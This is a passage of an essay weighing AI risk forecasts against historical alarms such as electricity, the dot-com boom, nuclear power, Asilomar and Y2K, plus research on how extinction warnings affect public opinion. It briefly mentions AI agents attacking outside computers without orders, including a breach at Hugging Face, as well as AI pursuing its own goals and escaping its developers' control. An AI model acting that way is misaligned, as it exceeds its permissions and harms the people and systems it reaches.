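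The forecasts soon shifted earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) attributes the change partly to METR's measure, which was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half, as previously assumed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed more cautious estimates to the original project, moved its own date for superhuman coders by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

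On 5 November, after 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic, METR published an estimate that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. It considered a factor of 1.3 to 3 plausible and thought AI had probably caused most of the increase. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as METR's estimate by November.

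Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares their fears, thinks they may have moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to examine. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the most important parts of METR's report, saying those parts could help competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

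The scenario's details have held up better than its critics expected. Marcus had called it a work of fiction. FutureSearch also found it far-fetched in 2025, but a year later pointed to several events that resembled it. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and its makers keep a later model to themselves. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had acquired its hacking skills in much the same way, and withheld it from the public. China is central to the plot but had done little that matched it. Todd puts the overall pace of events at 70 to 90% of the scenario's, although Anthropic's revenue in September was well above that of the story's leading company. However, Naam's figures show that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those in real work.

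A story this detailed will match some events by luck, and nobody has an agreed way to count the matches. Its main prediction, that AI will take over AI research and rapidly become superhuman, still can't be scored. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their changes in both directions, but a forecast that can move back by years and then forward by years within twelve months is too unstable to plan around a single date.

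### Why survival hardly tests a danger claim

Predictions of disaster are much harder to score than predictions of test results. Humanity's survival so far counts more against people who gave disaster a high probability than against those who gave it a low one, though sceptics sometimes treat it as a poor record for everyone who gave a warning.

Suppose one speaker puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10% a decade and another puts it at 0.1%. A listener finds them equally credible, so each starts at 50%. A decade then passes without disaster. The first speaker had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence, the first speaker's new credibility is

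0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47.

Ten years of safety have lowered the first speaker's credibility only from 50% to about 47%. If both speakers repeated their claims every decade, it would take about 280 years of survival to bring that credibility below 5%. A disaster would raise it to 99% at once, but if the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to revise their beliefs. So living people can only see weak evidence against the warning.

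Bolder claims are easier to test. Suppose one person puts the chance of a disaster within a year at 50% and another puts it at 1%, and a reader thinks they are equally likely to be right. After a year without a disaster, the reader should think the first person has only about a 34% chance of being right. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The short deadline makes this easier to test than most warnings. But "reasonable" could mean 5% or 40%, and six months without a disaster would be much stronger evidence against 40% than against 5%.

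Smaller events can provide better evidence, because people survive them and can compare their predictions with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Suppose our first speaker gives an 80% chance that AI agents will attack outside computers without orders within two years, and the second gives 20%. If we start with equal confidence in both, two years without an attack would lower our confidence in the first speaker on that question from 50% to 20%, and an attack would raise it to 80%. The breach at Hugging Face was such an event, but it tests only the forecasts of people who had stated their odds beforehand.

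Correctly predicting such an attack would support a speaker's view of extinction only if both predictions rested on the same reasoning. So far, accuracy on short-range questions has been little help in judging who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions in the 2022 tournament with the risks they expected by 2100, and found correlations close to zero.

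## How earlier claims about world-changing technologies aged

Forecasts about today's AI cover only a few years. Grand claims about other technologies go back much further, and many have had time to come true or fail. For each one, it helps to ask what people claimed, who they were and what they stood to gain, what happened and when, and how people remember the claim now.

### Electric power

In September 1878 Thomas Edison told the New York *Sun* that he had solved the problem of electric lighting, and that the wires bringing light to a house would also bring power and heat. He did not yet have a bulb that lasted. Shares in gas companies fell, and within weeks wealthy investors had financed the Edison Electric Light Company. Edison had a working bulb about a year later and opened a power station in lower Manhattan in 1882. His announcement was hype, because he overstated how soon he could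 deliver and attracted money by doing so, but he was right that the same wires would supply light, power and heat.

Factories took much longer to benefit. In 1900, two decades after Edison patented his bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories and only 3% of homes used electric light, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) revisited this history because economists at the time were puzzled that productivity was growing so slowly despite a wave of innovation in electronics and communications.

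According to History News Network, steam-powered factories stacked several floors around a single engine, so an owner who only replaced the engine with one big electric motor kept the cramped building and gained little. Owners saved much more by giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines on one floor in the order of the work. That usually required a new building, and few owners wanted one while the old one was still usable. David found that productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s, and he linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of these smaller motors.

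Productivity figures in 1900 showed almost no effect from electricity, and an observer might reasonably have called the electrical revolution hype. David's *Computer and Dynamo* stressed the need to judge computers over a long period. Some support came soon afterward, when American productivity growth picked up around 1995 and stayed high for about a decade. Economists now treat electricity as the standard example of a delayed revolution. But the lack of an early effect is not evidence that a technology is important, since the figures can look the same whether it is still spreading or will never amount to much.

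### The internet and the dot-com crash

In the late 1990s people at WorldCom, which carried much of the internet's traffic, said that this traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in 1998. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, checked what data he could find and concluded that traffic was roughly doubling each year. WorldCom sold network capacity, so it gained from the belief that the world would soon need far more of it. Telecommunications companies spent heavily on cables that stayed unused for years.

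The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78% of its value by October 2002. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 after an accounting fraud. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%, but the company survived. The number of people online kept rising throughout the crash.

People who predicted in 1999 that the internet would transform shopping, news and office work were right, but any who acted on that belief by buying the Nasdaq index at its peak had to wait 15 years for it to return to the same level. Sceptics were also wrong at times, as when the astronomer Clifford Stoll ridiculed the idea that people would buy books and newspapers over the internet in a 1995 *Newsweek* article. People now use "dot-com" as shorthand for a bubble, though hardly anyone would call the internet itself hype. A crash in the price of AI companies would therefore show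 that investors had paid too much or bought too early, but it would be little evidence of how far the technology will go.

### AI's own promises

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a program by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The program was a simple neural network that added up its input signals and adjusted the strength of each connection whenever it gave a wrong answer. After about fifty attempts, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The Navy was paying for the research and Rosenblatt needed it to continue, so both gained from the attention.

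That same year Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, nearly three decades after their deadline. Rosenblatt's approach suffered a setback in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn some very simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two switches was on. Networks with more layers can make such distinctions, but researchers did not yet have a good way to train them.

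In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field. He concluded that no part of AI had produced the major impact researchers had promised. His main explanation was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities grows much faster than a computer can examine them. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ten moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion sequences. Britain then withdrew support from AI research at most of its universities.

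Lighthill described the previous fifteen years accurately, but people who took his report as a guide to the next fifty were badly wrong. Later programs learned which possibilities they could ignore, many of them by using neural networks descended from the perceptron. Many AI researchers now remember the report as short-sighted, while critics of AI remember Simon's forecasts as a warning about the field's overconfidence. Both have a point, because the missed dates are good evidence that AI researchers have tended to underestimate how long progress takes, but did not reliably indicate what AI would eventually be able to do.

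### Do technologies follow a hype cycle?

The histories of the internet and AI resemble the "hype cycle", a well-known curve from the technology consultancy Gartner. In this curve, excitement about a technology climbs to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", then falls into a "Trough of Disillusionment" when early users report poor results. It then recovers along a "Slope of Enlightenment" to a "Plateau of Productivity", where the innovation "goes mainstream". Gerard, a critic of the idea, traces it to an earlier graph by a writer named Fosdick, which the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted for a report in 1995. According to Gerard, Fosdick had not presumed that technologies would follow this path.

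Most breakthrough technologies apparently don't follow Gartner's "hype cycle", in which innovation leads to excitement, then despondency, then wide adoption. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended an earlier analysis by the investor Michael Mullany, using decades of Gartner's placements of technologies on the cycle and some calculations of its own. It found that perhaps a fifth went through the whole cycle. Many others came into wide use without the dramatic rise and fall. The evidence is soft because the placements, which Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania called "vibe-based data", are Gartner's own judgements of people's mood.

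Even so, if only about one technology in five completes the cycle, two popular arguments about AI are unsafe. Some sceptics think a crash must follow the present excitement, and some enthusiasts think recovery must follow a crash. EngineerIT's *Gartner 2024 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies highlights developer productivity, total experience* quotes a Gartner analyst who said in 2024 that generative AI was "over the peak of inflated expectations". He was talking about what businesses expected. The abilities of AI models and the revenue of the companies selling them have both grown enormously since.

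### Nuclear energy

Nuclear energy prompted both a famous promise and famous warnings. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, he also expected those children to know of great regional famines only from history, travel effortlessly at great speed, and live far longer than their parents.

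Strauss had an interest in the promise, since his commission was responsible for promoting atomic power. But he was more careful than his reputation suggests. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, Wellock, the historian of the US nuclear regulator, writes that Strauss first said a serious government body ought not to make predictions, and then offered some "as a person". James Ramey, a former member of the commission, thought that nobody took the remark very seriously. In June 1956 Strauss opposed proposals in Congress for a major government programme of atomic power stations, saying that the country was not in a "kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reported at the time. This suggests that he did not simply want as many reactors as possible, although he may have objected mainly to the government paying for them.

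Nuclear power now provides a little under a fifth of American electricity and about 9% of the world's, and households still pay for electricity by the meter. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the American industry's decline began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although many people blame the public fear that followed it. By late 1975, power companies had deferred 122 and cancelled nine of the 191 American plants they had planned or begun, and they ordered only 11 more reactors between 1975 and 1978. Inflation had made it expensive to borrow money for construction, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had forecast. High costs hurt the industry more than public fear did, although fear contributed.

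Few people remember how Strauss qualified his prediction. According to Wellock, the chairman of the industry's trade association complained in 2003 that the phrase had "plagued" nuclear power since its early days.

The warnings came from scientists who had helped to build the bomb. In June 1945, two months before the United States used it on Japan, James Franck and six colleagues in Chicago told the government that a surprise attack would start an arms race. They thought other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union could need up to 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

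In 1946 some of the best-known physicists, including Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer, contributed to a short book called *One World or None*. It argued that there was no real defence against atomic bombs, that no country could keep them secret, and that only international control could prevent disaster. The scientists had no product to sell, but many were campaigning to keep atomic research out of military hands and so had a stake in who would run it.

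The scientists were right about the secret and largely right about defence. But the choice in the book's title was too stark, because it allowed for neither deterrence nor partial agreements. The great powers never agreed on international control of the bomb, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty years since. Luck may also have helped, particularly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the absence of a nuclear war doesn't show that the danger was small. People mostly remember these scientists as prophets and forget that their forecast of the politics was much worse than their forecast of the technology.

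### Recombinant DNA and grey goo

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes or antibiotic-resistance genes might escape from a laboratory and infect people. They had no evidence that this would happen, but said nobody knew enough to rule it out.

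About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the research could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that looked more dangerous. Some experiments would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these proposals into rules the following year.

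The scientists who raised the alarm were holding back their own research, so they were probably not trying to promote it. They did have a reason to set their own rules before politicians set rules for them. Recombinant DNA research of this kind has caused no known outbreak. The NIH relaxed its rules within a few years, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsibility, but James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake.

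The quiet outcome could mean that the containment worked or that there had been little to contain. In the late 1970s an NIH team tested the second possibility by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into laboratory bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, which suggested that the original fear was exaggerated for this kind of experiment. The early caution had delayed some experiments by about seven months, and several years of stricter rules followed.

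Fears about nanotechnology had even less evidence behind them. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) Eric Drexler, the leading promoter of building machines molecule by molecule, warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might consume the living world and turn it into "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, called for scientists to give up such research. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines could not work at all, and nobody has built one. In 2004 Drexler co-wrote a paper explaining that manufacturers would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Of all these cases, grey goo comes closest to criti-hype, because the alarm was about a capability that existed only in promoters' plans.

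### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so "99" meant 1999. Because of this flaw, known as the Y2K bug, a program might read "00" as 1900 on 1 January 2000 and miscalculate a pension or shut something down. Some people expected a nuisance, while others stored water and tinned food for the collapse of civilisation. Consultants who sold repairs gained from the worry. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, notes that Gartner, the company behind the hype cycle, played a leading role in both promoting concern and selling advice.

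A US Senate committee took a middle position in March 1999. It expected no more than "a bump in the road" at home, thought the worst effects would be abroad, and was particularly concerned about Russian nuclear power and missiles, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The United States spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 bug, and estimates of worldwide spending ran as high as $500 billion.

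*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found hundreds of problems but no serious disruption. Medicare payments were delayed, credit card customers were billed twice and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory". Sceptics said there had never been much danger, and officials said they had removed it. The sceptics' view prevailed in how people remembered Y2K. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories that mentioned Y2K in October 2003, and more than 100 treated it either as an unfounded scare or as the cause of a temporary boom in equipment sales.

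That verdict may be unfair because of the preparedness paradox, in which a warning that leads to successful prevention later looks like a false alarm. Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, argued that the media hype spurred a great deal of repair work in the final months, and that without the hype there could have been serious disruption.

The paradox is real, but people can use it to excuse any failed warning. Officials could credit their repairs for a quiet New Year whether or not the repairs had mattered. Quiggin argues that this made the incentives lopsided, because managers faced almost no risk of blame for spending too much on repairs but could face lawsuits if they spent too little and anything broke.

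One way to judge whether the Y2K bug was dangerous is to look at places that did not prepare. Suppose someone thinks the bug is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous, a well-prepared country has an 80% chance of a quiet New Year and an unprepared one has a 10% chance. If it is harmless, both are certain to have one. A quiet New Year in the prepared country should lower the person's belief that the bug is dangerous from 50% to only 44%, while one in the unprepared country should lower it to 9%.

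Quiggin thinks differences in how countries prepared for Y2K provided a rough test of whether the repairs were needed. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did little or nothing. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. All these places came through about as smoothly as the United States and Australia, and Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He thinks most organisations could have followed a policy of "fix on failure", waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it.

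The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Italy did prepare. Goodwin (2000) explains in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* that a widely repeated figure of £1.6 million for Italian spending covered only the running costs of the government's coordination office and left out billions that businesses and ministries had spent on testing and replacing systems. Russia did spend far less than Britain, but Goodwin reports that many organisations had found manual workarounds or set their clocks back, which postponed the repairs.

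The Senate committee was surprised by how little went wrong abroad. It suggested that other countries had done more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, that multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and that plans to switch to manual operation had worked well. Problems also went unreported. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of those countries. The committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said that people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

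Quiggin answers some of these objections. Having fewer computers may explain why poorer countries escaped, but it cannot explain Italy, where computers were widely used. And if countries that started late got by cheaply with American tools and experience, Australia could have done the same and saved much of what it spent. This is a good argument about Australia, but it can't apply to every country, because one of them had to develop the tools first.

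Evidence from before the New Year is less ambiguous. Many people's worst fears concerned chips embedded in equipment such as lifts and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of these chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs can't explain the difference, because the tests measured how often the chips would fail. The danger was more real for ordinary business software. A manager at the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's told Goodwin that its tills and crucial parts of its supply chain would have stopped. He was defending his budget, but a company could check such a claim by setting the clock forward on a copy of its system.

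The Y2K bug was real and repairs prevented many faults, but the fear of failing power grids was mostly wrong. A cheaper programme that fixed critical systems first would probably have been enough. People could have known much of this by the autumn of 1999, but they had already spent most of the money by then.

### How often alarms turn out to be false

Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms in a review that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They searched the literature on health and the environment and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as excessive regulation of a minor or imaginary risk. They then compared each claim with scientific reviews, starting with those of international bodies.

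To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not there. The chapter's list of cases breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
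| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would create or increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four false alarms was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. After twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths. An expert adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously an overreaction, given what scientists believed at the time. The other three concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

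Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), the main published criticism, addressed an earlier version of the same analysis. Cox welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the criteria could label even a nonexistent risk as real. He said the researchers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes, which would produce a low count of false alarms even if there had been many. Hansen and Tickner accept that the classification involves judgement and that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

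Four out of 88 also understates the share of false alarms, because the review reached a clear verdict of real or false in only 32 cases. The four false alarms make up one in eight of those. This is still not the rate for warnings in general, because the list contains only alarms that critics had already called false. A better sample would include every warning from a given period. Mazur came closer to this by studying 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He looked for early signs that separate true warnings from false ones, including who first raised the alarm, what biases its supporters had and how the media covered it.

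The definition of a false alarm matters even more for AI, because warnings about AI have so far produced far more argument than regulation. Hansen and Tickner did not count the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as a false alarm, because no government restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine for their children. Counting only mistaken regulations leaves out the harm a mistaken warning can do by itself.

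### The trouble with famous cases

People who argue about AI often reason from one past technology. They choose it from the cases they remember, which aren't a fair sample. Suppose people call 100 inventions revolutionary and ten of them are. If the public remembers eight of the ten successes and eight of the 90 failures, bold claims will seem to come true half the time, although the real rate is one in ten.

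The bias can also run the other way, because a collector of foolish predictions will remember Strauss's about electricity meters and Simon's about a chess champion, but leave out the engineers who correctly said in the 1880s that electric light would spread. Failed scepticism also makes a good story. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Enthusiasts have repeated his remark ever since, but hardly anyone quotes the sceptics who correctly doubted now-forgotten inventions.

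People also remember warnings selectively. A disaster that follows an ignored warning becomes famous, as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* did. When people heed a warning and nothing happens, they either forget it or remember it as a false alarm. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Treaties and diplomatic pressure may deserve much of the credit, or Kennedy may have overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb. Few people remember his warning.

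The cases in this section are famous too. They can show how a claim may go right or wrong, but they are not a sound basis for calculating the odds that the claims about AI are true.

### What carries over to AI

Edison, WorldCom and Simon were all wrong mainly about dates. The scientists who were alarmed about the bomb got the timing nearly right, while the general who expected slow progress was much further off. The difference is probably how many people had to change what they were doing. Electric motors transformed the economy only after thousands of factory owners had rebuilt their factories, whereas the bomb required a single government with a large budget and a few very good laboratories. AI may resemble both, because its spread through hospitals and offices depends on many separate decisions, but a few companies could build a much more capable model without waiting for anyone else.

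Knowing who profits is a poor way to predict who is right. Edison and WorldCom both had something to sell, but only one of them was right about the essentials. Neither Franck's group nor Berg's group had anything to sell, yet events bore out the claims of Franck's group much better.

The mice and the embedded chips offer a more useful lesson, because researchers tested the danger directly and did not have to guess whether precautions had worked when nothing went wrong. Testers can do something similar with AI by removing a model's safeguards in a closed environment to see what it can do. If a company then restores the safeguards and no attack follows, the earlier test still shows whether there was anything to prevent. Such tests work best for specific abilities, such as breaking into a network. They reveal much less about how a future model would behave if it had real power.

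The comparisons are also imperfect, because AI could spread faster than electricity did. AI might do some of the work needed to set it up in an office, which electric motors could not do, and most people already own the phones and computers they need to use it.

Campaigners who want a pause in AI development often cite Asilomar. In 1974 the researchers who could do recombinant DNA experiments were few enough for a letter to reach them, most worked at universities, and many depended on the same public funder. They gave up months of work, whereas an AI company that paused could lose its lead in a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Asilomar shows that researchers can agree to stop and then start again under sensible rules, but it provides little evidence that competing companies and governments would do the same.

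Y2K had a known date, a known cause and a known repair, and fixing it did not require anyone to give up a more powerful computer. None of this is true of the danger that an AI might pursue goals of its own. Quiggin's alternative, fixing things when they fail, is sensible for a supermarket till because the failure is small and the shop can recover. Narayanan and Kapoor, who emphasize resilience, also assume that people will be able to notice AI's failures and recover from them. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this will hold for a superintelligence.

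Finally, the best evidence about Y2K came from comparing countries that had prepared to different degrees. A danger from AI that could spread worldwide might leave no unaffected country to compare. If every leading AI company took the same precautions and nothing went wrong, sceptics and the alarmed could both claim to have been right, as they did in January 2000. If one company skipped them and lost control of its system, people could compare the results, but too late for the comparison to be useful.

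## What warnings do to public opinion

Whether a warning does good or harm depends on how people respond to it, not just on whether it is accurate. Critics of the warnings about AI expect them to draw attention away from harms AI already does. Campaigners hope the warnings will make people demand new laws. Others worry that too much fear, or too many false alarms, will make the public stop listening. Researchers have tested parts of all these predictions, mostly before the events of September 2026.

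### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The editors of *Nature* and Jack Stilgoe both put forward versions of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws concern away from harms AI does now. The hypothesis is plausible because people have limited attention, but reading about extinction might make someone think less about an unrelated subject, such as football, rather than about biased hiring software. It might even make her think more about hiring software by reminding her of AI.

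Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They preregistered their predictions, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't change them later to fit the results. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

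In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause various harms, or to be capable of causing them. They then realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. So in the second study, of 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

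The extinction headlines did make people take extinction more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis predicts that ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
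|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 predictions. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. By that standard, three or four of the 69 tests would probably look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

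Only one figure in the table supports the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than people who had read nothing. They may have been comparing the two, since a biased hiring program looks less serious beside the end of humanity. After correction, the probability of such a result by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual 5% limit, so it deserves some weight. But the same headlines seemed, if anything, to make present harms look more likely, and the larger third study found neither change.

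The third study found no effect, but it does not rule out a small distraction. Its figures imply that the true effect on the impact rating probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a distraction as large as the second study suggested is unlikely. Participants in the third study, even those who had just read five headlines about extinction, also considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

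Hoes said in a press release published by idw, a German science news service, that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, so months of alarming coverage could have a different effect. They also measured only individual concern. People can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but newspapers, foundations and parliaments have limited space, money and time to divide between them.

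The evidence on newspapers, money and law is thinner, and most of it comes from 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October came five months after the extinction statement, yet it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts money and lawmakers' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered harms such as threats to democracy and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were already handling those harms.

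Funding for work on AI's present harms seems to have grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect what they cared about before the warnings.

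An AI policy analyst who is closer to the side that worries about extinction compared Google searches from January 2022 onwards. When searches about existential risk rose, searches about AI and copyright tended to fall and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to rise. Most other topics showed no clear change. The analysis assumed that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

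The evidence on newspaper coverage is the weakest. Coverage of surveillance, disinformation and bias grew in four large news outlets between 2010 and 2021. Fast and Horvitz found that fear of losing control of AI also grew in the *New York Times* during part of that period, so the two subjects can grow together. But those figures end before the warnings of 2023. Interest in AI was also rising so fast that present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the warnings, which weakens all the evidence about institutions.

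In November 2026, voters in many American states backed limits on data centres, weeks after the loudest extinction warnings so far. Those warnings evidently had not stopped people worrying about their water and electricity.

### Belief without priority

Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still hardly think about it. For that person the issue has low salience, meaning that it ranks low among the things they consider important. The campaigner Noah Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 67% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and 72% worried about AI little or not at all. At least 39% must therefore have been in both groups.

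*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap. Around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters don't rank an issue highly, officials and lobbyists have more influence over it than public opinion does. A campaign for new laws therefore has to persuade people that a danger exists and also get them to sign petitions, write to officials or vote.

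### Which messages would move people to act?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which were most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition. Three messages concerned extinction, and the rest concerned jobs, children, inequality, mental health or weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw four random messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked lowest overall, and last or second to last with most groups of people.

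Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to pressure politicians over AI. Their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. All of them accept that AI might cause human extinction, so they probably did not hope for this result. But it supports the foundation's strategy of campaigning on everyday harms.

The method ranks messages against one another, so one has to come last even if they all work. Someone who would sign a petition about extinction, but would more readily sign one about jobs, would count against the extinction message whenever the two appeared together. The test also recorded only what participants said would move them. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.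 The theme that won the test may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages are weak. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how quickly something that keeps doubling will grow, and they find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

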